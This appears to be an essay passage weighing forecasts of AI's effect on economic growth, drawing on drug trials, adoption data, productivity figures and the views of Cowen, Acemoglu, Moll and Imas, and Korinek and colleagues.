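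Insilico Medicine (2026) reports a phase IIa trial that compared three dosing schedules with a placebo in 71 patients for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in those who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those who took the placebo. Existing drugs slow the loss of lung function but do not reverse it, so an improvement would be important. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

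In July 2026, Insilico announced a phase III trial that will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. The company says it takes 12 to 18 months to find a candidate drug, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years. That makes its search perhaps two or three times as fast, well short of the tenfold gain in the worked example. The treatment period in this trial will last almost as long as Insilico's typical search for a drug, and recruiting patients and analysing the results will add more time.

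Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. Its phase III results cover nearly 3,000 people (HCPLive, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*, 2026), and it beat a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA has given it a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027, about six months after the review began (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

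Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase I, but that this advantage may not last in later phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, so a well-designed molecule can pass it even if its target has little to do with the disease. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial. The results so far are too few to show whether AI raises the overall success rate, the improvement that would matter most while trials remain slow.

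### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics has no equivalent of the clinical trial. A computer can check a formal proof without patients, laboratories or permission. AI sped the field up dramatically in 2026.

Amodei notes that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals months, and those on people years or even decades. If testing limits progress, AI should speed up cell biology more than medicine, and mathematics, which doesn't need physical experiments, most of all.

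## How quickly will institutions adopt AI, and what do other forecasters expect?

The same gain from AI can look like a boom or like ordinary growth, depending on how long it takes. If AI doubles output over 15 years, it adds about 4.7 percentage points a year to growth, but only 1.75 if the doubling takes 40 years.

| Total gain in output | Points added each year over 15 years | Points added each year over 40 years |
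|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Doubling | 4.7 | 1.75 |
| Fourfold | 9.7 | 3.5 |

Cowen's extra half point of annual growth would add only 22 percent to output over 40 years. His low number therefore depends heavily on slow adoption, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If AI doubled output over 40 years, it would still add more than three times as much to annual growth as he expects, and he thinks AI will take less than 40 years to spread. So he must also expect its total effect on measured output to be fairly small, even after most organisations have adopted it.

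New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few holdouts remain. Suppose AI adoption follows this pattern, takes 40 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and eventually doubles output. AI then adds less than 0.4 percentage points to annual growth when adoption is at 5 percent, and 1.9 points when it reaches 50 percent. A small effect in the early years is therefore weak evidence about how large the eventual effect will be.

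### From electric motors to AI

Cowen's main precedent is electricity. In his July 2026 talk, he said the United States took 40 years to distribute it well. He expects AI to take less time, but much longer than the year or two that some people at Anthropic have suggested to him.

The economic historian Paul David explained in 1990 why electricity took so long to produce large gains in factories. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners had simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often meant a new building. The economist Justin Wolfers (2026) writes in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that personal computers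 took about 20 years to produce general gains and the Industrial Revolution took 60.

AI has some advantages over electric motors. It runs on computers that companies already own, and a developer can upgrade every customer's model overnight. It can also do part of the reorganising, such as writing new software. But people still have to agree on new jobs, budgets and responsibilities, and Cowen thinks they will have to do this in nearly every institution. He cites a Washington think tank that advertised for one person to do the work of a whole think tank with AI agents. He guesses that two-thirds of the conventional professionals who now prosper in London law, finance and consulting will lose their position over 20 to 25 years.

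He also expects political movements and new kinds of protectionism to slow AI down. He doubts they can stop it for good, because people can do AI work from other countries. That argument works well for consulting and software but poorly for hospital wards and public schools, which foreign competitors can't easily replace.

In the February 2025 post, Cowen also relied on the record of American growth. Income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for about 150 years, even as electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers arrived. Perhaps each invention only made up for the fading effect of earlier ones, and AI will do the same. The record is a reason to doubt any forecast of 10 percent growth, but it is less useful for choosing between 2.5 and 4 percent. AI also differs from earlier inventions, none of which could take over research or learn new tasks.

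The growth rate without AI is also uncertain. The think tank ITIF (2025) notes that American output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by only 1.6 percent a year since. If growth without AI would be below 2 percent, AI would have to add more than half a percentage point to reach Cowen's 2.5 percent.

### Markets, productivity and business use

In 2025, Cowen could point out that market prices showed no sign of a coming boom. That had partly changed by July 2026, when he described Anthropic as a trillion-dollar company in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). But a high valuation only means that investors expect one company to earn a lot, which it could do by taking business from others while the economy grows at its usual pace.

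Interest rates should be a broader signal. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow, so both push rates up. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. When AI raises growth to 5.4 percent, the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 7 percent. It reaches 8.3 percent when growth is above 15 percent. Inflation and government borrowing could easily hide a change of half a percentage point, so steady interest rates would be evidence against explosive growth but not against growth twice as fast as usual.

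Productivity has improved a little. Output per hour in American business rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to official figures reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures vary a lot. The increase over the whole year was 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is half a point above the average since 2007 but below the earlier postwar average. One such year could easily be chance. The measure also leaves out government and nonprofit institutions, so it covers little of what Cowen considers the slowest part of the economy.

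Estimates of AI's own contribution are smaller. According to Fortune (2026), Bank of America put the measured effect so far at 0.1 percent but expects it to be ten times larger eventually. Building AI has done far more for growth than using it. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) carries a report that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 points to American growth over the four quarters to September 2026. That boost lasts only while spending keeps rising. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that output figures can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting this spending, while understating its wider effect on productivity.

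Business use of AI is growing quickly from a low base. The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, which raised the figure to about 18 percent. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent said yes by October 2026, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

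AI use is surprisingly high in health care. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses the same census data, puts it at 27.6 percent in health care and social assistance in early October 2026, compared with 24.6 percent for all businesses. A clinic that drafts letters with AI counts as a user, so this doesn't show that health care is reorganising itself, but it is evidence against the idea that the sector will refuse to use AI.

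The clearest evidence that firms can use AI without yet gaining from it is a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four rich countries (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *Firm Data on AI*). 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Executives who used AI did so for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The surveyed executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a percent a year. They answered before most of the year's advances in AI, so they may now expect more.

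### Could newcomers replace slow institutions?

AI can spread even if slow institutions don't change, as long as new ones can take their customers. Cowen made a version of this argument in the July talk, when he predicted that "AI maniacs", people absorbed in the technology, will out-compete conventional professionals or the companies that employ them. Yotzov and colleagues also find that younger firms use AI more.

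Even successful newcomers need time. If they start with 1 percent of a market and their sales grow 30 percent a year relative to those of established firms, they would need more than 17 years to reach half the market. Software companies can grow faster because they can serve a million new customers without a new building, but the law limits how fast companies can grow in the sectors that matter most here.

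In medicine, newcomers could most easily take over work that doesn't need a hospital, such as reading scans, monitoring chronic illness and billing. But state licensing laws reserve much diagnosis and prescribing for people, and insurers and government programmes decide what to pay for. Many states also require government approval to build a hospital. Surgery and nursing would still require skilled manual work.

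Universities are easier to bypass. AI can copy much of their teaching, but not the value of a well-known degree or the accreditation that gives students access to federal aid. A newcomer would have to persuade employers to accept other evidence of ability. Cowen described a 15-year-old who was running an AI company, had terrible grades and hadn't thought about college. He expected the boy to do well. If many talented teenagers skipped college, universities could lose their importance without reforming.

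Government can save labour too. Jason Furman, who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks the council could work with about half its staff, EconoTimes reports. But nobody can open a rival tax office or court, so such a change would need a willing administration. Statisticians also value most government services at what they cost, so doing the same work with half the staff would make government output appear to fall. Measured output would reflect the gain only when the released workers produced something elsewhere. Competition could therefore shrink the slow half of Cowen's economy considerably but leave most of government in it.

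### What other forecasters expect

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He calculated that over ten years companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks and save about 14 percent of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent, or about 0.07 points a year. The method is sensible for small savings on existing tasks, but the result depends on what AI could do at the time. It also leaves out new products and faster research.

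In July 2026, Acemoglu told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that he would revise the estimate "a little bit, but not radically". He said models had improved faster than he expected, but the practical applications that smaller companies need had developed slowly. Cowen said he would be shocked if AI did not add at least half a point, and again cited the computer boom of 1995–98. Acemoglu replied that companies had been making the necessary investments for 20 years before that boom, and that average productivity growth over the whole period was unremarkable.

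Most economists are closer to Cowen. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Chicago Fed (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). Every group's median forecast for annual growth in 2025–29 was about 2.5 percent, while official and private forecasts were about 2 percent. For 2045–49, economists again predicted 2.5 percent, and AI experts predicted 3 percent.

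The survey then asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them. Economists gave this only a 14 percent chance. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.3 percent in 2025–29 and 3.5 percent in 2045–49, while AI experts expected 3.7 and 5.3 percent. Even then, economists expected adoption to hold growth well below double digits. Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed mainly about the economic effects of capable AI, rather than about how capable it would become, so better models alone may do little to resolve that disagreement. The survey closed in February 2026, and only a small fraction of the experts it invited took part.

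Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though they say they are "not making a forecast". Growth of 4.7 percent a year, which is within that range, would double output in 15 years. Under their baseline, AI would add four to six times as much to annual growth as Cowen expects.

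They argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once:

- Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on the automated goods, instead of shifting to personal services and things that remain scarce.
- Companies have to find buyers and invest enough to supply them.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
- AI has to automate research and make technology itself improve explosively.

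Moll has also bet that American output per person will not rise by 15 percent or more in any year through 2033. He pays $80,000 if he loses and receives $20,000 if he wins. Patel and the philosopher Will MacAskill took the other side. At those odds, the bet is worth taking if they think such a year has more than a 20 percent chance, so taking it does not show that they expect one. Moll would also win if growth ran at 10 percent for years, even though that would prove the argument he made with Imas wrong.

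Korinek and colleagues, working for Anthropic's research institute, show that one of the five conditions may be unnecessary. They describe three scenarios, which they say "are not predictions", and give them no probabilities. In the modest scenario, output by the start of 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. Growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15.4 percent with hardly any help from faster research, and without robots.

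Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for about a tenth of the work it could affect. By 2030 this share rises to 20 percent in their modest scenario, 40 percent in the substantial one and 60 percent in the extreme one, which needs extremely fast adoption. The three paths hardly differ before 2028, so we cannot tell from today's data which one we are on.

The extreme scenario also requires an enormous investment boom, which is Moll and Imas's third condition. The capital stock becomes 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. If American capital is worth about three years of output, the extra capital would cost almost half of today's annual output every year for three and a half years, on top of the roughly one fifth the country normally invests. That seems a stronger reason to doubt the scenario than any of its assumptions about AI's abilities.

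Charles Jones, a co-author of the scenarios and of the weak-link simulations, began paid work in mid-2026 at Anthropic, which benefits if people expect its products to transform the economy. Acemoglu and Moll were among the outside economists who commented on a draft. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

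Anthropic's leaders have made bolder statements than its economists. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder, predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent. In October 2026 he argued that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions resembling a technological singularity (EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026)). That figure matches the extreme scenario. Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent is also a claim about what AI could do, and Moll and Imas report it without a date.

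| Source | Annual growth | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points extra (productivity) | Ten years | Prediction |
| Cowen | About 0.5 points extra | Several decades | Prediction, "very much a guess" |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2.5% | 2025–29 and 2045–49 | Prediction |
| The same economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3%, then 3.5% | 2025–29, then 2045–49 | Conditional prediction |
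| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | Next 10–15 years | Baseline, not a forecast |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | Year to January 2030 | Scenarios |

### Longer lives in the growth figures

None of these numbers measures health, because output figures count what people spend on treatment and not the years they gain from it. A cheap pill that replaced years of hospital care could reduce measured spending on health. When Cowen defended half a point of extra growth, he also said in the same conversation that a well-educated 20-year-old today can expect to live to 100, partly because of AI.

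Longer life can also lower output per person. In a population with equal numbers of people at every age, where everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 80, 56 percent of people work. If everyone instead lived to 100 and still retired at 65, that share would fall to 45 percent. Output per person would fall by a fifth, even if each worker produced as much as before. People would have to work until about 76 to keep output per person the same.

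In 2003, Nordhaus, the economist who studied the price of light, estimated that the gains in American life expectancy over the twentieth century were worth about as much as the growth in all other consumption. If he was right, living standards improved about twice as much as measured consumption did.
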